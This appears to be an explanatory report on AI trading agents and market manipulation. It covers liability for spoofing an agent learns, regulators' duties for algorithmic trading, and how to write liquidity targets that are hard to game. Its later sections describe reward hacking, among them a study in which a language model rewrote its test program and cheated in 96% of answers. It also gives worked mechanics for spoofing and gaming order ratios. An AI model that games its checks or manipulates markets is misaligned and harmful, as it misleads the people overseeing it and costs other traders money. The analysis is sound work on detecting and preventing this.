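| | US derivatives law | US securities law | EU Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-off quotes that meet a duty | Not spoofing if the maker would let them trade | Usually no deception, since everyone can see the price | Probably no false signal |
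| Self-trading for rewards | Breaks the ban on wash sales if deliberate | Illegal if meant to fake activity or defraud somebody | Probably a false signal, whatever the purpose |
| Spoofing written by a person | Illegal | Illegal if meant to mislead | Illegal |
| Spoofing learned by an agent told to make money | Unclear, because nobody may have intended to cancel | May depend on whether the owner was reckless | Probably a false signal |

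A market maker who bids $9.18 for a stock that trades at $10 is of little use to anyone, but he does this openly. If he breaks any rule, it is more likely to be a term of his contract or an exchange rule than the law against manipulation. His legal position is weaker if his program cancels every reward-earning order as soon as somebody might trade with it. He may not want to move the price, but the ban on spoofing on US derivatives exchanges requires only an intent to cancel before execution. He can answer that he is willing to trade with ordinary customers and cancels only when the price moves. An investigator could test this by checking whether the program ever leaves an order in place when an ordinary customer is about to fill it.

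Someone who trades with himself for rewards can argue that the false volume was only a by-product. This defence is stronger against section 9(a)(1), which requires a purpose of creating a false appearance, than against a charge of fraud. Gu said he wanted the rebates, but the court still ruled against him. When two programs of the same firm trade with each other by accident, the firm may not have intended to create a false appearance. The CFTC's case against Coinbase over its two programs rested instead on the volume figures the company had recklessly reported.

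The same spoofing strategy is much harder to judge if a learning agent found it. Byrd's agent learned to place false bids in a simulated market because this raised its profit. If a firm ran such an agent in a real futures market, nobody at the firm may have intended to cancel any particular order. Prosecutors can't charge the agent because it isn't a legal person. The Commodity Exchange Act makes firms liable for what their employees and agents do, and the CFTC used this provision to hold Coinbase liable for an employee's wash trades. But the provision's wording, "agent, or other person", suggests that the agent is a person whose intent can pass to the firm.

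Lawyers have begun to treat this as a practical problem. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that scienter is harder to analyse when no individual formed the relevant intent. Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in his article series *Agentic AI And Securities Law* that a system optimising an objective is hard to fit within the concept of intent under Rule 10b-5. In September, he wrote that he had originally assumed manipulative strategies that no human designed were hypothetical. This suggests he no longer thinks so, although there still appears to be no publicly documented case from a live market.

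### Reading intent from the design

One answer is to infer the owner's intent from how he built and used the agent, much as the jury did with Coscia. Investigators could look at what he rewarded the agent for, the actions he allowed it to take, his test results, and what he did when something looked wrong. For example, rewarding the agent for unfilled orders on one side of the book and trades on the other would suggest that he intended to manipulate the market.

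If a trading agent runs on a language model, investigators may also be able to read the instructions its owner typed. In February 2026, a ruling in the criminal case *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) held that lawyer-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' working papers didn't cover a defendant's written exchanges with an AI platform. The ruling is about privilege, although *The Legal Fallout Of AI-Driven Market Manipulation* (Haeberle, 2026) presents it as a landmark for cases about AI market manipulation. According to the law firm Dorsey, prosecutors accuse Heppner of cheating investors by lying about a loan, and he used the chatbot to prepare his defence. The case is relevant here only because instructions to a trading agent could also become evidence.

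Coscia's three cancellation conditions made sense only if he didn't want his large orders to trade. It is harder to infer intent from a reward for profit, because honest and dishonest firms both use one. If an agent trained this way learns to spoof, its suspicious cancellations come from training. If 100 firms train agents for profit and three of the agents learn to spoof, all 100 owners had the same intent when they started.

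The inference of intent becomes much stronger once the owner knows what the agent is doing. If a firm's compliance staff notice on Monday that the agent's large bids never fill, and the firm leaves it running on Tuesday, the firm has chosen to continue. But a test based on knowledge also gives firms a reason not to check how their agents trade.

### Blaming the owner for carelessness

Liability for recklessness partly solves this problem, since an owner can be reckless about a danger he deliberately avoided investigating. A firm that gives an agent a fast connection, rewards it only for profit and never checks its cancelled orders would struggle to argue that spoofing was unforeseeable, now that researchers have published experiments in which agents learned to spoof. Regulators can also penalise firms they supervise for failing to oversee their own trading, even if nobody meant to mislead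 anyone.

A firm could also test its agent in a simulated market before deploying it. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes such markets as useful for studying manipulation because researchers can include the detailed mechanics of trading and model how other traders respond to a manipulator. A firm that found spoofing in such a test and deployed the agent anyway would look reckless.

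A careful firm may still fail to catch its agent spoofing. Byrd's steered agents may have found ways to mislead other traders that his recogniser missed. If a firm had run every sensible test and its agent spoofed anyway, a rule based on carelessness would leave the other traders with their losses. Courts may also judge the firm with hindsight, because the one test that would have caught the spoofing seems obvious once it has happened. In derivatives, the CFTC's guidance says recklessness is not enough for a spoofing charge, so the agency would have to use its fraud rule or charge the firm with poor supervision.

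### Judging the effect

The remaining option is to hold the owner responsible for the agent's effect on the market, regardless of intent. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued in 2021 that opaque learning algorithms can undermine market-abuse laws built on tests such as intent and causation. A rule based on effects would not require proof of intent, and the EU's Article 12 already comes close to one.

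But orders placed in good faith can also mislead other traders. For example, a market maker who posts duplicate orders on several exchanges makes supply look larger than it is. Suppose he earns $2,000 a month from a rarely traded stock, and under strict liability he faces a 1% chance each month of a $500,000 penalty for a pattern he never planned. His expected penalty is $5,000 a month, so he will stop quoting the stock. Strict liability would then reduce the liquidity it was meant to protect, probably most of all in thin markets, where market makers earn too little to cover the risk.

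It can also be hard to show what effect the orders had. We don't know how other traders would have behaved without Sarao's false orders on the day of the flash crash, and an investigator would face the same difficulty with a learned strategy. Article 12 makes this easier for regulators, who need only show that the orders were likely to give a false signal, but honest traders are then more likely to fall under the rule too.

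A milder rule would make the owner give back only what the agent earned. This would give honest market makers less reason to quit, but it would also give careless firms little reason to improve. If an agent makes $100,000 by spoofing and the regulator catches half of such cases, the firm still expects to keep $50,000. The repayment may also cover very little of the harm. In Byrd's simulation, the agent gained only a small fraction of what the order-book traders lost. In the Coscia case, however, Ripple accepted the $1.4 million gain as a reasonable substitute for the victims' losses, partly because calculating those losses was impractical.

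Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) reports that Hall would rather see Congress address these questions soon than leave them to trial-and-error enforcement. Congress could set different tests for different consequences. There is a good case for letting a regulator stop an agent and recover its profit based on the false signal alone, because the owner has no strong claim to money earned by misleading people. It is much harder to justify prison without intent, or large fines without at least carelessness.

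EU law partly works this way. The crimes in the 2014 directive require intent, but countries must also allow civil fines for manipulation of at least €15 million or 15% of a company's annual turnover, even when nobody intended it. Regulators must consider how responsible the company was when setting the fine. So an owner whose agent learned to spoof could be liable under Article 12 no matter how careful he had been, but his care should reduce the fine.

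## What do regulators require before and during automated trading?

Regulators require a firm to test its trading program, limit the orders it can send, monitor it while it trades, and be able to stop it immediately. Meeting these duties is a starting point for a firm that wants to show it was careful. The exchange must also watch for manipulation. Regulators wrote many of these duties to address malfunctions, such as a program selling a thousand times more shares than intended. An agent that supplies misleading or useless quotes can pass many of the checks because it may be working as designed.

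In the EU, most of a firm's duties come from Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which is binding and has applied since January 2018. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing on how national regulators should supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, so it explains existing duties without adding any.

These duties apply whenever a computer decides any detail of an order other than where to send it, such as its timing, price or quantity. According to the briefing, they apply even if a person approves every order, so a firm can't avoid them by having an employee approve the prices a language model chooses. The duties don't apply if the model only points out an opportunity and a person decides what to do and places the order.

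### Testing before use

A firm must test its program away from the live market, and again after any material change, to make sure the program doesn't behave in unintended ways, contribute to disorderly trading or break the exchange's rules. Before the program goes live, the firm must also set limits on what it can trade, how large its orders and positions can be, and how many exchanges it can use.

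The regulation also requires a stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm reached in the past six months. This is a useful check on the firm's computers, but a spoofing program could pass it easily.

Learning agents make it harder to decide when to test again. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If an agent's average order size grows by 2% a day, no single day's change looks unusual, but the average doubles in 35 days. To notice this, a firm would have to compare the agent with the last version it tested rather than with the previous day's version.

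How a firm defines a trading strategy also affects what its tests can catch. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic, in one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective by itself. It worries that some firms will count almost everything as one strategy, while others will claim to have thousands. If a firm tests the part of its program that posts large bids separately from the part that sells shares, each may look harmless, because only the combination misleads anyone.

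The firm must also review its programs and controls once a year and write a validation report. Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the programs work. ESMA concludes from this that the programs should be explainable, and that firms must be able to say how AI affects their trading decisions. The EU's AI Act currently adds little, because it does not class trading programs as high-risk.

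### Limits on orders

Before an order reaches an exchange, the firm's systems must check the order's price, value and quantity, how many messages the firm is sending, and how many times a strategy has executed without review. These checks also cover market makers' quotes. The firm sets the limits based on what it trades and how much risk it accepts.

Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader can't override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader but let them continue. It wrote this guidance after reviewing firms' controls in 2024, as a follow-up to a flash crash in the Nordic markets in May 2022.

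That crash began with a mistake at Citigroup in London. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the trader could dismiss a list of 711 warnings without reading them all. A hard block on the whole basket would have prevented the sales.

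A firm must also apply its limits to the whole order, not just to the pieces an algorithm splits it into. Otherwise, under a limit of 10,000 shares, an order for 50,000 could get through as 100 orders for 500 shares each.

None of this would stop the spoofer who bid for 6,000 shares of the imaginary stock at $9.97. The limits in this table are invented, but they would be reasonable for a firm that trades the stocks of large companies.

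| Check | Limit | The false bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the midpoint | 0.3% away |
| Value | $1 million | $59,820 |
| Quantity | 20,000 shares | 6,000 shares |
| Messages | 500 a second | One to place it, one to cancel it |
| Repeated executions | 50 without review | None, because it never trades |

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, even when a customer's program sends the orders. EU law also makes a broker responsible for customers who trade through its connection, and ESMA expects the broker's checks to be separate from any the customer has.

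### Watching and stopping the program

The trader in charge of a program and independent risk staff must both monitor it while it trades, and their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's waiting orders on every exchange.

The SEC's first case under the market access rule was against the broker Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, old code left on one of Knight's servers sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

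A firm may run its agent on another company's software or language model. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend such a program without the supplier's consent and to have access to its test records and performance data. The firm remains responsible for the program.

A kill function cancels waiting orders, but it doesn't sell the shares an agent has already bought. Using it may also conflict with a liquidity target. If a contract requires quotes for 90% of a 390-minute trading day, a firm that switches its agent off for an hour to investigate a strange pattern misses the target. EU market-making agreements excuse market makers in exceptional circumstances, but a private contract or an exchange's reward formula may not. The people who watch the agent then have a financial reason to leave it running.

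Surveillance is the duty aimed most directly at manipulation. EU firms must run automated surveillance of their own orders and trades, while exchanges must monitor their members and report suspicious activity to regulators. These systems may catch the false bid if a trader repeats it often enough. But a trader who earns rewards for large quotes that customers never reach isn't necessarily misleading anyone, so there is no reason to flag him.

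### Targets set by regulators

Some rules set numerical targets of their own, usually to discourage traders from sending and cancelling huge numbers of orders. EU law told exchanges to cap each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. Delegated Regulation 2017/566 defines this ratio in two ways:

Ratio by number = (orders ÷ trades) − 1

Ratio by volume = (quantity ordered ÷ quantity traded) − 1

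A member breaches the cap if either ratio exceeds it. Suppose the cap is 50 and a member sends 1,000 orders for 500 shares each, of which ten trade in full. Both ratios are 99. If the member then sends ten more orders for a single share each and they trade at once, the ratio by number falls to 49.5, but the ratio by volume is still 98.8.

To lower the ratio by volume as well, he would have to trade about 4,900 more shares, which would cost $98 at 2 cents a share. He could keep sending all his original orders and would meet the target by taking liquidity from other people.

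The ratio by number is also a poor way to find spoofers. In the jury's figures for the Intercontinental Exchange, Michael Coscia placed about 31,600 orders, of which roughly 3,650 filled, so his ratio was below 8. If his average order there was 16 times the size of his average trade, his ratio by volume was around 137.

Charging for orders can make markets less liquid. In April 2012, the Italian stock exchange began charging members who sent more than 100 orders per trade. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne compared the affected stocks with others that the fee didn't cover. They found that displayed depth fell sharply and trades moved prices more. The effect on spreads was less clear. Some of the lost depth may have been duplicate orders that could never all have been filled, but the larger price movements suggest that real liquidity fell too.

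In the same month, Canada's market regulator introduced a different charge, which brokers paid on every message, including orders, changes, cancellations and trades. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that messages fell by about 30% and the bid-ask spread rose by about 9%. Using data on individual traders, they linked both changes to fast market makers quoting less. The two studies aren't fully independent evidence because they cover the same period of the eurozone debt crisis, but the trader-level data make the Canadian explanation more convincing.

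Canadian traders responded to the fee by sending fewer messages, but they had no ratio to manipulate. The Italian fee did give traders a reason to add trades, though the market-wide changes in depth and prices don't show whether they did so or only sent fewer orders.

A fee on the Oslo exchange had a milder effect. From September 2012, the exchange charged members for sending more than 70 orders per trade, but it didn't count orders that stayed in the book for at least a second. Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found that spreads, depth and volatility hardly changed. They think this was because the exchange designed the fee to spare people who supply liquidity.

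Regulators could also forbid traders to cancel an order too soon. During negotiations over the EU's trading rules in 2012, members of the European Parliament proposed a minimum of half a second, but the final law left it out. Such a rule would probably have ruined Coscia's strategy, since he cancelled most of his large orders within milliseconds. It would have done little to stop Navinder Sarao, whose orders could stay in the book for much longer. It would also hurt honest market makers, who couldn't withdraw outdated quotes in time and would charge more to cover that risk.

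Italy instead introduced a tax in 2013. It charged traders 0.02% on orders they cancelled or changed within half a second, if these made up more than 60% of their orders that day. A trader could avoid the tax by waiting slightly longer than half a second, which at least left the quote available for that time.

### When a company pays for liquidity in its own shares

A company that pays a broker to trade its shares risks being accused of manipulation, because the broker trades to influence the market. EU law lets national regulators exempt these liquidity contracts as an accepted market practice if they think the benefits to the market outweigh the risk.

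To qualify for the exemption, the company must give the broker only a limited amount of cash and shares, and the broker must decide independently when to trade. It must publish what it has done, and it can't use the contract to push the price in a chosen direction. ESMA's 2017 guidance, which isn't binding, suggested limiting the broker to 15% of a liquid share's average daily volume, or 25% for an illiquid one. In 2018, the French regulator adopted a practice with looser limits despite ESMA's objection.

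For an illiquid share with a daily volume of 20,000 shares, the limit would be 5,000. The broker therefore can't produce most of the volume himself, as Coinbase's employee did on some days. But if frightened investors want to sell 30,000 shares, the broker has to stop buying after 5,000, when they need him most. The limit also doesn't restrict the prices he offers.

These exemptions cover shares and other financial instruments. The EU's separate regulation for crypto assets also bans manipulation, but it has no system of accepted market practices, so a token issuer who hires a market maker can't rely on approved limits of this kind.

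### The Bank of England's warnings

Officials at the Bank of England have discussed the risks of AI trading agents for several years, mostly in non-binding speeches and reports. An early example is Jonathan Hall's speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). Hall (not the lawyer of that name mentioned earlier) sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK's financial stability. He was giving his personal views and stressed that he was describing possible future agents.

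Hall imagined an agent called Flo that tries to predict other traders' orders. Flo is rewarded for profit and might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable. It would then have a reason to make a shock worse, though this might not be visible on a normal day. Hall connected the danger to Goodhart's law, since traders maximise their own returns while the public wants a stable and efficient market.

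He proposed testing such agents in simulated markets with other agents and giving them strict loss limits and a kill switch. He also suggested training them on the regulators' rule book. Firms would need to check that an agent had learned to value compliance and not just to avoid getting caught. Byrd's experiment shows how difficult this would be, because his steered agents' low spoofing scores could have been a sign of either. A rule book may also help an agent find loopholes, as the language models did in the study by Liu and colleagues.

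Hall put the responsibility on the manager who chooses to use the agent. A manager who relies on a simplified explanation of a complex model is still responsible if the model does something the explanation left out. In a later webinar, described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall called finance a good test of whether people can align AI with their goals, because finance already has written rules.

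In April 2025, the committee warned that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act to cause it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* set out plans to monitor AI's risks but no new duties for trading firms. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

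In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, for a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank rejected this description in April and said it was running simulations to learn whether AI agents would trade as a herd (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

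The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further in June when she asked in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) whether markets need a kill switch that could limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether an agent's objective could include the public interest. She raised both as subjects for research and said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work.

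A market-wide stop can help. During the crash of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. But somebody has to notice the danger first, and an agent that displays depth it always withdraws causes no crash on an ordinary day, so nothing would trigger the stop. A stop would also prevent honest market makers from quoting.

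On 12 November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a new warning from Hall that agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee met a week later, and its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) states that recent incidents had shown a growing risk of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions. It calls for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, but contains no new rule for trading agents.

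Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey published by the Bank and the FCA in October, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms that let agents trade could be much lower. The committee considered that firms had so far made limited use of such agents in systemically important functions.

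### Are new rules needed?

International bodies have mostly produced reports and recommendations, which don't directly bind trading firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned in November 2024 about firms' dependence on the same AI suppliers and about models that trade alike. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. The Financial Stability Board has since drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, including testing and management oversight.

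The case for keeping the present rules is that they apply to a firm whatever technology it uses. A firm must test a learning agent because the agent trades, and the firm's duties still apply if nobody understands the model. In 2024, Hall thought it unclear whether regulators needed to require firms to train agents on the rule book, since managers are already responsible for making their algorithms comply. The FCA has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI. A rule written for today's models could soon be out of date, and the more exact its targets, the easier they would be to game.

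In the United States, the CFTC took a similar approach in 2020, when it withdrew a detailed proposal on automated trading and instead required exchanges to follow broad principles for preventing and limiting disruption. Neither the CFTC nor the SEC appears to have adopted a rule specifically for AI trading agents since then.

Breeden's main counterargument is that regulators didn't design the current framework for autonomous agents, and that firms can't realistically have a person approve every action. She said more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed". Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) described this as her first signal that AI needs its own regulation, which somewhat overstates her remark.

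Her point about human approval is a good reason to update rules that depend on it, but the EU's order limits and kill function mostly don't depend on it. A computer can block an oversized order in a fraction of a second without a person's approval. For a single firm whose agent supplies false liquidity, the bigger gap is that none of these duties requires the firm to measure what outsiders pay. That gap would exist even if people wrote every line of the program, so a rule aimed only at AI wouldn't close it.

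The argument for new rules is stronger when many agents react in the same way. Suppose ten firms each offer 500 of the 5,000 shares in an order book, and all their agents withdraw when prices start to move quickly. A firm that tests its own agent finds that 4,500 shares remain after it withdraws, which looks safe. But if all ten withdraw together, no shares remain. No firm can discover this by testing on its own, because it doesn't have its competitors' programs.

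A regulator could at least run such a test with artificial agents. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are doing something similar in Project Logos, which studies AI agents in simulated markets. Because its agents act as portfolio managers, the project may show how they compete to sell, but not whether AI market makers would keep buying.

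## How can a liquidity target be written and tested so that it is harder to game?

Regulators don't require a trading firm to measure what outsiders pay, but an exchange or token issuer can write that cost into its target. Even then, the target will be an imperfect measure of what the exchange or issuer wants. Research by economists and computer scientists on the effects of strongly rewarding people or programs for an imperfect measure helps to decide how much of a market maker's pay should depend on a score.

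### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides his effort among several tasks when his employer can measure only some of them. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creative thinking because the tests don't cover it. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is

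Reward = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The worker spends d fewer units of effort on the unmeasured task for each unit he adds to the measured one.

Suppose an exchange can measure displayed depth but not a maker's readiness to stay when prices fall. One more unit of effort is worth $10 if spent on depth and $15 if spent on staying. If each unit of effort on depth displaces d units of effort on staying, the exchange should pay $10 − $15d for depth. When d is 0.4, it should pay $4. When d is 0.8, the formula gives −$2, so paying for depth does more harm than good. But if the same pricing software makes both tasks easier, d may be negative, and the exchange should pay more than $10.

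In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure his care, and careless work is worth nothing to her. A bonus for speed would draw all his effort away from care, so she should pay a fixed fee. This works only because the builder will do some good work without a bonus. A reinforcement learning agent won't, because it can't learn from a reward that is the same whatever it does. An exchange can pay a trading firm a fixed fee and rely on the firm's wish to have its contract renewed, but the firm still has to give its program a number to maximise.

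### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which pressure on a measure can break its relation to the goal:

- Regressional: the score includes luck, so the top scorers are partly the luckiest. If half the variation in makers' scores is luck, a maker who scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better.
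- Extremal: the relation holds in the ordinary range but not beyond it. A 2-cent spread usually means cheaper trading than a 4-cent spread, but a spread of a hundredth of a cent may come from orders for one share.
- Causal: raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Investors' interest in a stock increases both volume and liquidity, but an exchange that raises volume with a trading contest may not make the stock any cheaper to trade.
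- Adversarial: somebody with a different goal exploits the measure, as wash traders do when volume earns a reward.

A longer scoring period reduces the effect of luck but does nothing to stop a wash trader. The damage also depends on how large the errors in the score can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal curve, high scores are still a good sign, though a weaker one than they appear. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, a higher score can mean a worse result among the top scores. Volume is vulnerable to this because wash trades can inflate it enormously. A cap on what counts, like Gemini's limit of 250 contracts per order, limits the error.

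### When a score is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks two strategies in the opposite order from the true reward. They proved that if an agent can choose from a continuous range of strategies, an unhackable proxy must rank all of them exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are useless proxies, such as one that gives every strategy the same score.

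An example with invented numbers shows why this is so demanding. The exchange's score puts these three programs in the right order:

| Program | Benefit to customers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful quotes every day | 10 | 10 |
| Large, distant orders | 1 | 6 |
| No quotes | 0 | 0 |

A fourth program offers useful quotes on half the days, chosen at random, and none on the others. On average, its benefit and score are both 5. The distant orders score higher, although the fourth program benefits customers five times as much. To avoid this ranking error for every such mix of days, the exchange would have to score the distant orders at exactly 1.

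If the agent can choose only from a finite list of strategies, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. A firm could therefore let its agent choose among a few quoting programs that the firm has already tested, provided the agent can't mix them. However, the agent then couldn't discover a better program.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since an agent may never find the strategies that a proxy misranks. Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors use a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under it, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward is hackable if maximising it yields less true reward than some reference strategy. For a liquidity target, the natural reference is the market without the agent. An exchange can at least try to measure whether customers pay less when the agent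 is there.

### Writing the target

The procedure below follows from these results and from the ways of gaming liquidity described earlier. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure together.

| Step | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the customers and their order size | Whole orders, before brokers split them | Brokers' time and some confidentiality |
| Score what outsiders pay | Trades, the taker's side, and the midpoint when each order began | Better records and a noisier score |
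| Give stressed periods more weight | A sign of stress that the agent can't influence | Higher pay for makers who stay |
| Exclude related accounts | The owner of each account | Identity checks and some lost genuine trades |
| Keep some measures for checking only | The full order book over time | Analysts' time and less openness |
| Compare with the agent's absence | Similar assets, or periods without the agent | Possibly worse trading while it is away |

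An agent can look good or bad depending on which customers the test counts. In the 1,000-share order book example, the agent saved a buyer of 100 shares $1 and cost a buyer of 1,000 shares $11. If the exchange weighs every dollar equally, the agent provides a net benefit only if there are more than 11 small orders for each large one. Past orders are an imperfect guide to this ratio because they leave out customers who gave up on large orders.

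The exchange can combine the next three steps in one score:

Cost to outsiders = Σ(w × q × c) ÷ Σ(w × q)

For each order, q is the number of shares and c is the cost per share, measured from the midpoint when the customer started to trade. The weight w is 1 in calm periods, higher in stressed ones, and 0 if the taker is related to the maker.

An agent can distort c by moving the midpoint. If the best bid is $9.99 and the best ask is $10.01, a bid for one share at $10.00 raises the midpoint by half a cent. Every purchase then looks half a cent cheaper, though the buyers pay the same. Sales look more expensive, so the tactic works when most customers are buying. The exchange can prevent this by leaving the agent's own orders out when it calculates the midpoint.

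The weights given to calm and stressed minutes can reverse the result. Suppose an agent saves customers 0.5 cents a share in the 351 calm minutes of a day and costs them 3 cents a share in the 39 stressed ones, with equal volume in every minute. On a plain average, the agent saves them 0.15 cents a share. If stressed minutes count three times, it costs them about 0.38 cents. To set the weights, the exchange has to judge how much more its customers need to trade in stressed minutes. It could define stress by the volatility of a broad share index, which one agent can hardly influence, but it would then miss a crash in a single stock.

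Wash trades can improve this score too. If the agent trades with a friend's account at the midpoint as much as outsiders trade, the average cost falls from 3.6 cents to 1.8. Excluding trades between accounts with the same owner won't exclude these. The exchange can also limit any one taker's share of the total weight, so that the agent would need many friends to get the same effect. But this limit gives too little weight to a genuine fund that is the only large customer.

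### Measures for checking only

A coding experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows why some measures should stay out of the reward. A language model had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and earned its reward when a test program accepted the answer, but it could also rewrite the test program or the puzzle. The researchers checked separately whether the answer was right, but never used this check in training.

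Two of the eight models that went straight into this training learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. After the same reward training, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its answers. Its test results looked excellent, and only the separate check showed that it had stopped solving the puzzles.

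An exchange can't check liquidity exactly, as the researchers could check the arithmetic, so it would have to use other imperfect measures, such as how quickly depth returns after a large trade, or what outsiders pay at order sizes that earn makers no reward. If the score an agent is paid on keeps rising while these measures get worse, someone should investigate. But if the exchange drops every maker who does badly on these checks, they become part of the target and lose their value. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, adds that participants gradually work out secret measures from who gets rewarded, and may find the secrecy unfair.

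Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. An exchange could go further by training an agent to maximise the proposed score in a simulated market and then checking what the simulated customers pay. As in the earlier trading experiments, the result would depend on how realistically those customers behave. Developers of coding models do something similar. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on training one such model, describes adversarial screening and audits throughout training, which were meant to stop agents from passing tests with published fixes instead of repairing the code themselves.

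### Scoring the agent again

With a target based on what the buyer of 1,000 shares pays, the agent in the order book example gets a very different result.

| Measure | Agent's apparent contribution |
|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 2 cents narrower |
| Asks on display up to $10.05 | 4,600 more shares |
| Cost of buying 1,000 shares | 1.1 cents a share more |

Comparing 3.6 cents a share with the earlier 2.5 assumes that the agent drove out the maker at $10.02. If that maker left for another reason, the buyer would have paid 4 cents a share without the agent, so the agent saved him 0.4 cents a share.

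A test that switches the agent off would have to last long enough for competitors to come back. The other maker probably wouldn't return for one day, so a one-day test would compare 3.6 cents with 4 and show a saving from the agent even if the agent had driven that maker out.

Another check is to compare the stock with similar stocks without the agent. If trading costs in those stocks rose by 0.6 cents over the same period, perhaps because the whole market became more volatile, only 0.5 of the 1.1 cents is attributable to the agent. But if the maker who left began quoting in one of those stocks, he made it cheaper to trade, so the comparison exaggerates the agent's harm.

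Even a fair comparison may take too long, because a buyer's cost also depends on price movements unrelated to the agent. If these movements give the cost of individual orders a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, the exchange needs about 660 outside orders before the agent's arrival and 660 after it for a difference of 1.1 cents to be twice its standard error. In a stock with five such orders a day, collecting them would take more than six months on each side. Calculating the cost from displayed orders gives a faster and less noisy answer, but it includes shares that the agent will withdraw.

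The agent may also learn to provide liquidity only for the order size that is scored. If the exchange scores orders of 1,000 shares, the agent can offer exactly 1,000 at a good price and nothing more, even if a customer wants 1,500. The exchange could vary the scored sizes at random, in line with what its customers trade. This makes the trick less profitable, but it also adds noise to a score that is already noisy.

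### Limits, penalties and human review

Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B from cheating. One was to deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from its reward of 1 whenever it passed the test by cheating. With these penalties, the model cheated in under 20% of its answers and kept improving at the puzzles. Instructions not to tamper with the test reduced cheating faster but made the model worse at solving puzzles, and with the stricter instructions it stopped solving them altogether. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best. The model then almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. A firm that trains its agent to imitate successful market makers might likewise benefit from excluding those who farm rewards.

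The penalties worked partly because cheating was easy to detect. The model could cheat only by editing a file, and any edit shows up when the file is compared with the original. An exchange can detect trades between two declared accounts of the same firm almost as reliably, but it detects spoofing much less reliably. An agent penalised for suspicious-looking orders may learn to make them look innocent, which was also the concern about Byrd's steered agents.

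An agent will also accept a fixed penalty whenever it gains more by cheating. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning, argues for constraints instead, with penalties that adapt during training. *IR³* (2026) applies this idea to reward hacking in language models: the penalty rises while the average amount of hacking is above a ceiling and falls while it is below. The agent can still cheat sometimes, since the ceiling applies only to the average, and somebody still has to measure the cheating.

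An exchange can avoid both problems by blocking an action, for example by cancelling one of the two orders before a trader trades with itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that employers should restrict a worker's other activities when they can't measure the worker's main job well. But an exchange can only block behaviour that it can define exactly.

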